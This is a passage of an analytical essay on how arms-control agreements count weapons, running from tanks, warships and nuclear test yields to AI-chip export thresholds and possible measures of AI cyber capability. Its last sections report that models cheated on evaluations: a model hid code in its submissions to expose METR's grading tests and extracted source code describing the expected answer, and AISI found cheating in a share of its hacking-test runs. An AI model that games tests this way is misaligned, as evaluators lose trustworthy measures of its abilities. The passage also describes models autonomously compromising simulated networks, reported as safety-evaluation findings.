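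The movement also made the Soviet figures hard to check. A Congressional Budget Office memorandum, printed with chief American negotiator James Woolsey's statement *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, reports that some NATO officials first suspected the Soviet Union of hiding up to 40,000 weapons. American intelligence had lost track of equipment as it moved east. Three months later, revised American estimates differed from the Soviet figures by less than 2,000 to 3,000 weapons.

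### The June 1991 pledges

The United States and its allies would not ratify the treaty while these disputes continued. On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union made two pledges that settled them.

The first was legally binding and dealt with the reassigned units. The Soviet Union could keep the 3,738 items in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, but it had to cut the same number of tanks, artillery pieces and armoured combat vehicles from its other forces. It could also keep the 1,701 personnel carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces, as internal security equipment, but could not add to them. Neither side had to abandon its interpretation of Article III. The Soviet Union accepted that, in future, all land-based equipment in the five categories would count, whichever organisation held it, unless the agreements specifically exempted it.

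The Soviet Union had to destroy or convert half of its 933 extra tanks in Europe. It could withdraw the other half beyond the Urals if it destroyed an equal number there. When American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 was 466.5, the Soviet negotiators called destroying half a tank "absurd" and agreed to 467. The destruction beyond the Urals had to leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm it, but other countries had no right to send inspectors.

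The settlement also let the Soviet Union meet part of its obligation under the look-alike rule, by converting 753 MT-LB personnel carriers into look-alikes that the army could keep but that no longer counted. Converting a vehicle essentially meant removing the seats from one side and welding in ammunition racks, so that it could carry fewer soldiers.

The second pledge was political and covered equipment that had already gone east. The Soviet Union promised to eliminate at least 14,500 items, including 6,000 tanks, within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force. That was about a quarter of the equipment it had moved. It also promised not to turn the rest into a strategic reserve or store it in a way that would allow a rapid return to Europe.

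### Did the limits make an invasion less likely?

By the end of the reduction period in November 1995, the countries in the treaty had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. Because the count ignored quality, they could choose their worst equipment. NATO members with surplus modern weapons passed some of them to allies with older equipment, and the allies destroyed their oldest models instead. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected the United States would not have to destroy anything.

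Destroying the oldest equipment lowers an army's strength less than the count suggests. If an army has 500 older tanks scored at 1.00 each and 500 newer ones scored at 1.34, and it destroys 400 of the older ones, its number of tanks falls by 40 percent but its total score falls by only 34 percent. The Soviet Union's reductions were still large enough to matter whatever the age of the tanks.

The treaty's main purpose was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack across Central Europe. Its effect is hard to separate from the collapse of the Warsaw Pact, which happened at the same time. The Congressional Budget Office's 1991 memorandum used weighted scores to estimate the balance of ground forces in the central region, and its results allow a rough division of the credit:

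| Situation | Eastern forces compared with NATO's |
|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact in 1988 | 1.5 to 1 |
| After the Pact's own cuts and German unification | 1.2 to 1 |
| Soviet Union alone, after the Pact's collapse | 1.0 to 1 |
| Soviet Union alone, after the treaty's reductions | 0.6 to 1 |

By these figures, political change had already removed the Soviet advantage, and the treaty then gave NATO a clear lead. The Soviet army would also have had to cross Poland, Czechoslovakia or Hungary, whose forces might have resisted it. The treaty was therefore only part of the reason the threat of a surprise attack ended.

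The treaty did make the change harder to reverse. A new Soviet government could not legally have rebuilt its forces west of the Urals beyond its own ceiling, even though its former allies were no longer using their full share. It could have built up forces farther east, but they would have had to travel more than 1,500 miles to reach NATO's border, and inspectors would probably have noticed large numbers arriving at bases in the treaty area. Woolsey called the treaty's restraints "not perfect fences, but useful ones", which seems fair.

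Soviet leaders accepted equal numbers despite NATO's advantage in quality. Lippert writes that Mikhail Gorbachev was already cutting his forces, partly to help the Soviet economy and reduce tensions with the West, and wanted an agreement that would commit NATO to reductions too. Both sides could accept a simple count because they wanted fewer weapons in Europe, and NATO was much more worried about the number of Soviet tanks than about their quality.

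### Why Russia left

Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and completed its withdrawal in November 2023, during its war against Ukraine. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty. No party left over the treaty's rule of counting old and new tanks equally.

The treaty's equal ceilings for two alliances did contribute, because one of the alliances had ceased to exist. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their weapons still formally counted toward the eastern group's total. The Baltic states joined in 2004 without being parties to the treaty, so it did not limit forces on their territory. Russia also objected to the separate limits on the northern and southern flanks of the treaty area, which restricted where it could station equipment inside its own borders.

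The parties had tried to correct the count in 1999 by signing an adapted treaty that replaced the alliance totals with national and territorial ceilings. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia cited their refusal when it suspended the original treaty.

Lippert argues that his weighted system could adapt more easily when countries change alliances, because negotiators could move a country's points from one side to the other. But the 1999 treaty had already dealt with changing alliances while counting every tank as one. That treaty failed because of the dispute over whether Russian troops should leave Georgia and Moldova, which a more accurate score for their tanks would not have settled.

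## Have limits on performance worked better than counts of items?

Limits on performance have kept individual weapons from growing, which counting them cannot do, but they have also given designers an exact figure to build up to. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the weight of warships and the calibre of their guns. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the power of underground nuclear explosions. American export controls limit the speed of the computers and chips that companies may sell abroad without a licence. In all three cases, deciding how to measure performance caused about as much trouble as choosing the limit.

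### Warships by the ton

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first naval treaty in Washington in February 1922. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), combines limits on single ships with limits on fleets:

| Class | Largest ship | Largest gun | Total tonnage (US and Britain / Japan / France and Italy) |
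|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 each / 315,000 / 175,000 each |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with two of up to 33,000 allowed | 8 inches | 135,000 each / 81,000 / 60,000 each |
| Other warships, including cruisers | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | No limit |

A ship's displacement is its weight, which equals the weight of the water it pushes aside. Guns, armour and engines are all heavy, so a designer who wanted thicker armour on a ship of fixed weight had to accept fewer guns or a lower speed. A tonnage limit therefore restrained the whole design, much as a throw-weight limit did for missiles, and nobody had to agree on what each part was worth.

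The delegates still had to decide what a ship's weight should include. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. No ship ever sailed in that condition. The obvious method was to include some of the fuel, but the United States objected because its ships had to carry enough to cross the Pacific. If fuel counted, an American ship would have less weight left for guns and armour than an Italian ship built for short trips in the Mediterranean.

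Each government measured its own ships and had to report the standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draft (depth below the waterline) of every new battleship or carrier. The other governments had no right to inspect the ships.

### Why every navy built the same cruiser

The British delegation wanted about 70 cruisers to police the empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The conference gave up on limiting the number of cruisers and limited only their size. According to Naval Gazing, the delegates based the limit on the British Hawkins class, already among the largest cruisers in service.

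Until 1922, most navies had been building smaller cruisers with 6-inch guns. After that, they built ships of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) called this "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although it held that the fighting in the First World War had given European navies no reason to want one. A 7,000-ton cruiser would probably lose to a 10,000-ton one, so once one navy could build the larger ship, the others had to match it. By 1931, navies had built, started or planned about 70 treaty cruisers.

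As early as December 1924, the Press Association's *Dodging the Treaty* described a 10,000-ton ship designed by the naval architect Sir George Thurston. Its nine guns could fire 2,246 pounds of shells in one broadside, compared with 600 pounds for a wartime light cruiser.

Since every ton counted toward the limit, American builders saved weight by welding plates instead of riveting them and by using aluminium. The navy paid them bonuses for saving tonnage. According to *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, an American newspaper report from after the 1930 treaty, the first eight ships each came out about 1,000 tons under the limit because designers had left a wide margin for fear of exceeding it. The ships had so little armour that senior officers joked about tin ships. Designers used the spare weight for armour in later American cruisers.

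Governments also stretched the rules. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, but could not keep them within the 33,000-ton limit. The treaty let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines, and the United States claimed this allowance for the new carriers. It listed them at 33,000 tons with an asterisk, although they displaced 36,000.

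Japan reported false figures. Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American wartime identification sheet, lists a class of Japanese cruisers at 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 tons "estimated". Fuel may explain part of the gap, and Japan had rebuilt the ships by then, but historians agree that they were well over their declared weight from the start.

The sheet also shows why other navies had trouble proving it. It gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a draft of 14 feet 9 inches. A box of that size would hold about 555,000 cubic feet, and since a ton of seawater fills about 35 cubic feet, it would displace about 15,900 tons. A ship's hull fills only part of the box:

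- At 8,500 tons, the hull would fill 54 percent of the box, which is normal for a fast cruiser.
- At 14,000 tons, it would fill 88 percent, which is closer to the shape of a barge.

The published dimensions therefore fit the official weight. If the ship was heavier, it sat deeper in the water than the sheet shows, and a foreign observer could not easily measure the difference. *Naval Gazing* estimates that a navy could hide an excess of about 30 percent by reporting a false draft. Japan's older heavy cruisers were also overweight, but the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class*, a similar sheet, still lists them at exactly 10,000 tons.

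### Closing one gap after another

The same five powers met again in London in 1930. Their new treaty, reproduced as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited total tonnage in the classes that the first treaty had left open, though France and Italy did not join that part:

| Class | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons, at most 18 ships | 146,800 tons, at most 15 | 108,400 tons, at most 12 |
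| Other cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large, long-range ships, while Britain wanted many smaller ones. The treaty let the United States exchange any of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers each. If it exchanged all three, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's. The negotiators seem to have chosen the exchange rate to make the totals match, without working out how many light cruisers equalled a heavy one in battle. This avoided the argument over weightings that the scores for tanks and aircraft would later cause.

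The 1930 treaty also closed a gap in the definition of an aircraft carrier. The 1922 definition left out carriers of less than 10,000 tons, and Japan had begun building one, the *Ryujo*, planned at about 8,000 tons. The new definition applied to a carrier "whatever its displacement".

Designers, however, adapted their ships to each new limit. Since the treaty now limited the number of heavy cruisers, navies built "light" cruisers that were almost as large and carried up to fifteen 6-inch guns. The U.S. Naval Institute essay had pointed out that such a ship could fire two to three times as many shots a minute as one with the same number of 8-inch guns. Japan built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns in mountings that it could later replace, and by 1942 the ships carried 8-inch guns.

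The treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons. It also exempted ships of up to 2,000 tons if they carried no torpedoes, could go no faster than 20 knots, and had no gun over 6.1 inches and no more than four over 3 inches. The United States built two gunboats almost exactly to these limits, with four 6-inch guns each. Japan tried to fit much of a destroyer's armament into torpedo boats of under 600 tons. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of its crew.

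A third treaty in 1936 abandoned the limits on total tonnage. According to Naval Gazing (2019), it capped new cruisers at 8,000 tons and battleship guns at 14 inches, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches unless all five powers signed, and Japan did not. Japan had already given notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty, mainly because it wanted a fleet equal to those of Britain and the United States. As with Russia and the CFE Treaty, the method of measurement was not the main issue.

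Historians disagree about how much these treaties achieved. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the ten-year "holiday" in battleship building a fiction, because competition moved to cruisers and submarines. Naval Gazing thinks the 1922 treaty stopped an arms race and saved money. The tonnage supports Naval Gazing. By Arms Control Wonk's figures, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, as much as 77 treaty cruisers weighed, but built only 18 such cruisers. Some of the ships it gave up were old and near retirement, but the new cruisers replaced only part of the tonnage the treaty removed.

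### Why the size of a nuclear test was hard to measure

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit did not take effect until the end of March 1976, and the United States used the delay to test several larger devices.

A distant government could estimate the yield of a test from the earthquake waves it produced. Seismologists measure the pressure waves that travel through the Earth and convert them into a magnitude, written m_b. For explosions of this size in hard rock, magnitude rises with yield roughly as follows:

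m_b = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the geology of the test site. The United States had calibrated its formula mainly on its own tests in Nevada, where the hot upper mantle absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan is older and colder and absorbs less. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a larger signal abroad than an American explosion of the same yield.

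Suppose the constant *a* is 4.45 in Kazakhstan and 4.10 in Nevada, a difference within the range seismologists found. A 150-kiloton Soviet test would then have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada constant would calculate a yield of about 440 kilotons, nearly three times the limit. If the analyst corrected for only 0.2 of the 0.35 difference, the result would still be about 240 kilotons.

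This error led to many of the American charges of cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) alleged Soviet violations and criticized the treaty for having no guarantee of verification. The Reagan administration called several Soviet tests a "likely violation".

Many seismologists disagreed. One group estimated yields from surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and are much less affected by this bias. They found that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in yield, at close to 150 kilotons. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, also said that statistical studies of Soviet tests were consistent with compliance.

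Seismic estimates also had random error, even when they were well calibrated for geology. American officials said that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. If a government tests exactly at the limit, about half of unbiased estimates will be above it. Random errors largely cancel out over many tests, so a whole series is better evidence about compliance than any single test. The two governments had allowed for some error in 1974, when they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

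Weapon designers could also work within the limit by testing large warheads at reduced yield and relying on calculation and earlier tests for the rest. The American W88 warhead, which entered service on Trident submarines around 1990, has an estimated yield of 475 kilotons. The treaty thus made large new warheads harder to develop but did not prevent them.

### Measuring at the test site

The 1974 treaty included a remedy for the geological bias. Each side was to give the other data on the geology of its test sites and the exact yields of two past tests at each site, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and American critics of the treaty opposed ratification because they could not verify Soviet yields.

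The Reagan administration preferred a direct measurement called CORRTEX. Before a test, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the nuclear device. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, starting from the end nearest the device, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. In the same rock, a faster shock wave means a larger explosion. Officials put the possible error at about 30 percent. The mantle beneath the test site does not affect the measurement because it is made close to the explosion, but technicians still need to know the properties of the rock around the device.

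The two countries tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. Soviet specialists measured an explosion in Nevada, and American specialists measured one in Kazakhstan. Each test also supplied an independently measured yield for calibrating the seismic formula. A protocol signed in June 1990 allowed either side to use on-site measurement and seismic stations on the other's territory for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the experiments.

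Reaching this point had taken sixteen years, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the United States never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion. The experiments did show that rivals could measure each other's weapons tests at close range, and that much of the dispute about Soviet cheating had come from the American formula.

### Speed limits for computers

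Governments have also used performance thresholds to decide which computers their companies may sell to rivals. From the early 1990s the United States and its allies rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Officials calculated the score from a machine's design, without running programs on it. The formula gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one.

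Ordinary computers quickly exceeded the thresholds. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a personal computer that the American government classified as a weapon. In 1996 an American company could sell a computer of up to 7,000 Mtops to a civilian buyer in China or Russia without a licence. The limit rose to 28,000 in 2000 and 190,000 in 2002, 27 times the 1996 limit. Limiting each machine also did little to stop buyers from connecting many computers below the threshold into one powerful system.

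In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted calculations per second. APP multiplies a computer's peak speed on 64-bit numbers by 0.9 if it uses vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it does not. A computer with a peak speed of 10 teraflops therefore scores 9 with vector processors and 3 without them. The threshold rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 29 by 2018.

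APP counted only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or longer. That suited weapons simulation and weather forecasting, which need precise numbers. Most AI calculations use numbers of 16 bits or shorter, so a chip could be very powerful for AI and still have a low APP. The controls on AI chips therefore needed a different measure.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of two conditions:

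- Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second condition mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of connected chips. But a chip had to meet both conditions, so Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, had only to slow the connections. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links and the same speed for most AI work. The table uses the company's specifications, rounded, and gives speed as total processing performance (TPP), the name that the rules later adopted for the first measure:

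| Chip | TPP | Link speed, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Engineers could work around the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software that let the chips calculate while data was still moving between them.

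In October 2023 the United States dropped the link-speed condition, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Officials also expected manufacturers to split a powerful chip into several smaller ones, so they added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Depending on its density, a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 could be controlled.

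Nvidia then designed the H20. The rule covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell outside both thresholds, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. It was much slower than the H100 at raw calculation, but its memory was faster, and the rule did not limit memory bandwidth. Fast memory helps most when a finished model is answering users, because the chip has to keep reading the model from memory. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, citing its memory and link bandwidth. The government began granting licences that summer.

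### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit the total performance of the chips a country could import, as well as the performance of individual chips. Its "AI diffusion" rule would have given most countries an allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

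The next change loosened the controls on China. According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee. On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials reviewed licence applications for such chips. They had normally refused them, but would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

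The new threshold is very close to the TPP of one existing product, AMD's MI325X, which is about 20,900 by AMD's specifications. Nvidia designed chips to fit under the threshold the government set in 2022, whereas the government evidently chose the 2026 threshold to admit chips already on sale.

The rule also makes it harder to design chips specially for China. Only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared can qualify, and the exporter has to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. The rule counts any connection to memory that is left out of the link speed figure as memory bandwidth, so a designer cannot keep bandwidth out of both figures.

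An independent laboratory in the United States, with no Chinese ownership and no financial interest in the sale, has to check samples from every shipment. The bureau also limits the TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau to half the TPP of the same product sold for use in the United States. If American customers have received 400,000 units, at most 200,000 can go to China and Macau.

### What a threshold gains and what it invites

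A performance threshold limits how good a permitted weapon can be, which the 1972 freeze on missile launchers largely failed to do. Under the 1922 treaty, for example, a navy could not replace an old battleship with a new one of 45,000 tons. But a threshold alone does not limit the number of weapons, and navies used this freedom to build cruisers after 1922. The 1930 treaty limited both performance and numbers, and its main failures came from false reporting and exempted classes of ship.

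The number of items matters even more if several weaker ones can do the work of a stronger one. A weapon designer learns less about a large warhead from two 75-kiloton tests than from one 150-kiloton test. But a buyer of slower AI chips can make up much of the difference by buying more, if the links between the chips are fast enough. That is a good reason for the American rules to limit total performance as well as the performance of each chip.

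Thresholds also last longer in some fields than in others. The 150-kiloton limit has not changed in fifty years, because a kiloton is the same amount of energy now as it was in 1974. The limits on computers went out of date within a few years, because computers of the same speed became cheaper and more common. Thresholds for fast-moving technologies therefore need a procedure for revising them. The naval powers arranged to review their limits after eight years, and the United States rewrote its chip rule after one year.

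The United States could act that quickly because it needed no agreement from China. Suppliers impose export controls on their own companies, so China may still build or buy any chip it can and has no duty to let anyone count or test what it has. In a treaty, both governments would have to agree on the threshold, every later change to it, and who does the testing. China would be unlikely to accept a laboratory that must have its headquarters in the United States.

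## What could be counted in an agreement on AI cyber capability?

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November 2026 that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), he hoped for a global agreement and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. An agreement on AI cyber capability would need something to count, and there are at least five candidates:

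| What to count | Who can see it | How well it tracks offensive capability | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, or the electricity data centres use | Other states, at least for large sites | Poorly | Use many small sites or rent chips abroad |
| Training runs above a set amount of computing | The developer | Loosely, and mainly when a model is new | Split up the run, or improve the model afterwards |
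| Models, classed by their best test result | Whoever runs the test | Best of the five, within the limits of the test | Test weakly or not at all |
| Copies of a model running at once | The operator | Well for the number of attacks, badly for their quality | Start extra copies when needed |
| People or firms with unrestricted access | The company that supplies the model | Well for criminal misuse, badly for states | Share one account |

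### Chips and electricity

AI chips are the closest equivalent to missile launchers. A few large factories make them, and most of the powerful ones are in data centres, big buildings with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. With a cap on chips or data-centre power, each government would know roughly how much AI of every kind its rival could run, much as the SALT ceilings made the size of missile forces more predictable.

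A cap would reveal much less about hacking. The same chips can run a chatbot or a network break-in, and a break-in needs very little computing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. At that price, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

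Adding computing power to a single attack brings diminishing returns. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the test, compared seven earlier models in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It found that performance rose "log-linearly" with the computing used in each attempt, meaning every tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress. A state with ten times as many chips could attack ten times as many networks at once, but it would not get ten times as far into any of them.

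A better model therefore makes a data centre more dangerous without changing the count, just as MIRVs did with missile silos. Installing a new model also involves no construction that a satellite could see. A government could also rent chips in a third country, or spread its own over sites too small to attract attention.

An agreement could instead limit declared training runs above a threshold of computing, a measure the European Union's AI Act already uses to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Only the developer sees a training run directly. A threshold also mostly covers large new models, and a model can improve after its main training run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better in hacking tests than the version AISI had examined a few weeks before, but AISI does not say how much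 computing the improvement took. A developer could stay under the threshold by dividing a run into stages or by training a small model on the answers of a large one.

### Copies and accounts

The number of copies of a model running at once limits how many networks a state can attack at the same time. It also affects the chance of breaking into one particular network, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

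1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy of a model has a 30 percent chance of breaking into a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent with five copies and 97 percent with ten. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is only partly true because the copies share blind spots and an early failure may alert the defenders. Extra copies do not help against a single target if the model always succeeds or never does. A cap on copies would therefore protect a given target best against models of middling ability.

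Negotiators would struggle to define a copy. One loaded copy of a model can work on many separate tasks at the same time, so it could carry out many intrusions. Counting tasks instead would help, but models work at different speeds. In the test that cost $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6, so the newer model could finish nearly three attacks in the time the older one needed for one. An operator could also run few copies in normal times and start thousands more in a crisis, faster than a state could put warheads back on missiles.

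AI companies already limit who gets their strongest systems. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Anthropic gave the improved version of Mythos Preview to its partners. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first and planned to open it to paying customers over the following days. The public versions contain safeguards against cyberattacks, so an agreement could define "unrestricted access" as use of a model without those safeguards. The supplier would know how many customers had such access.

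That number would help governments keep dangerous models away from criminals. It would be a poor limit between states, because an intelligence agency counts as one customer and can run as many copies as it can afford. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers had the same fault. The number would also be meaningless for a model whose developer had published its weights, the numerical values that make it work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private.

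### What the British tests measure

A test result is the only candidate that measures hacking ability directly. AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

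AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, in results from April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

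In May, AISI raised the figure for GPT-5.5 to 3 of 10 and reported 6 of 10 for the later version of Mythos Preview. The later version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and the April version had never completed it. AISI had cautioned against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial equipment.

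Ten attempts are too few for a precise score. If two versions both had a true success rate of 45 percent, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more completions about one time in four. So the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, though the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

The Last Ones also leaves out much of what an attacker would face. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI planted the weaknesses in an order that leads to full control of the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show whether the model would succeed against good defences.

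AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company doing secret commercial research. It has separate account systems for corporate, management and research computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI did not plant a route through it. The model had to recover the scrambled password of the research systems' administrator, and received no other instructions.

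AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one run cut short by an unrelated fault. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

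Zero Energy still had no security team to respond to alarms. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation. A mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. The network had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

Some differences from real networks made the test harder, because the range had none of the neglected old systems that many organisations keep. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

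Other tests of the same models have less dramatic results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a commercial tester of AI models, tried the model on current software and hardware that anyone can buy. It gave the model a goal but planted no flaws, so the model had to find a weakness that already existed in the product.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
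| Irregular's tests on real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular's tests on real products, medium | 15% | 30% |

In the last row, GPT-6 Astra is twice as successful as the older model. GPT-5.6 Sol looks harmless on Zero Energy, but The Decoder reports that in July it had the best result of any model on The Last Ones.

A fourth test, ExploitBench, gives the model a known vulnerability and asks it to build a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used it in a joint British and American study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100 percent. Britain and the United States evidently agreed easily on a common test, but they are allies and were measuring another country's model. If a government's own models were being counted, it would have reason to prefer whichever test made them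 look weakest.

### A score needs its own counting rule

Even on a single test, the score depends on how the examiners count cheating. METR (2026), a research non-profit, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with 50% success. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

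METR could treat those attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle figure is so uncertain because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

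Cheating is also common in hacking tests. AISI looked for it in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These runs would be particularly hard to handle in an agreement on cyber capability, because a model that breaks into the testing software has shown the skill the agreement is meant to limit. On Zero Energy, AISI counted runs as solved even though its own router mistake had helped the models. METR usually counts an attempt as failed if it exploits a bug in the test environment.

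The harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory, can change a score even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 on puzzle games, unrelated to hacking, whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent with a harness that kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

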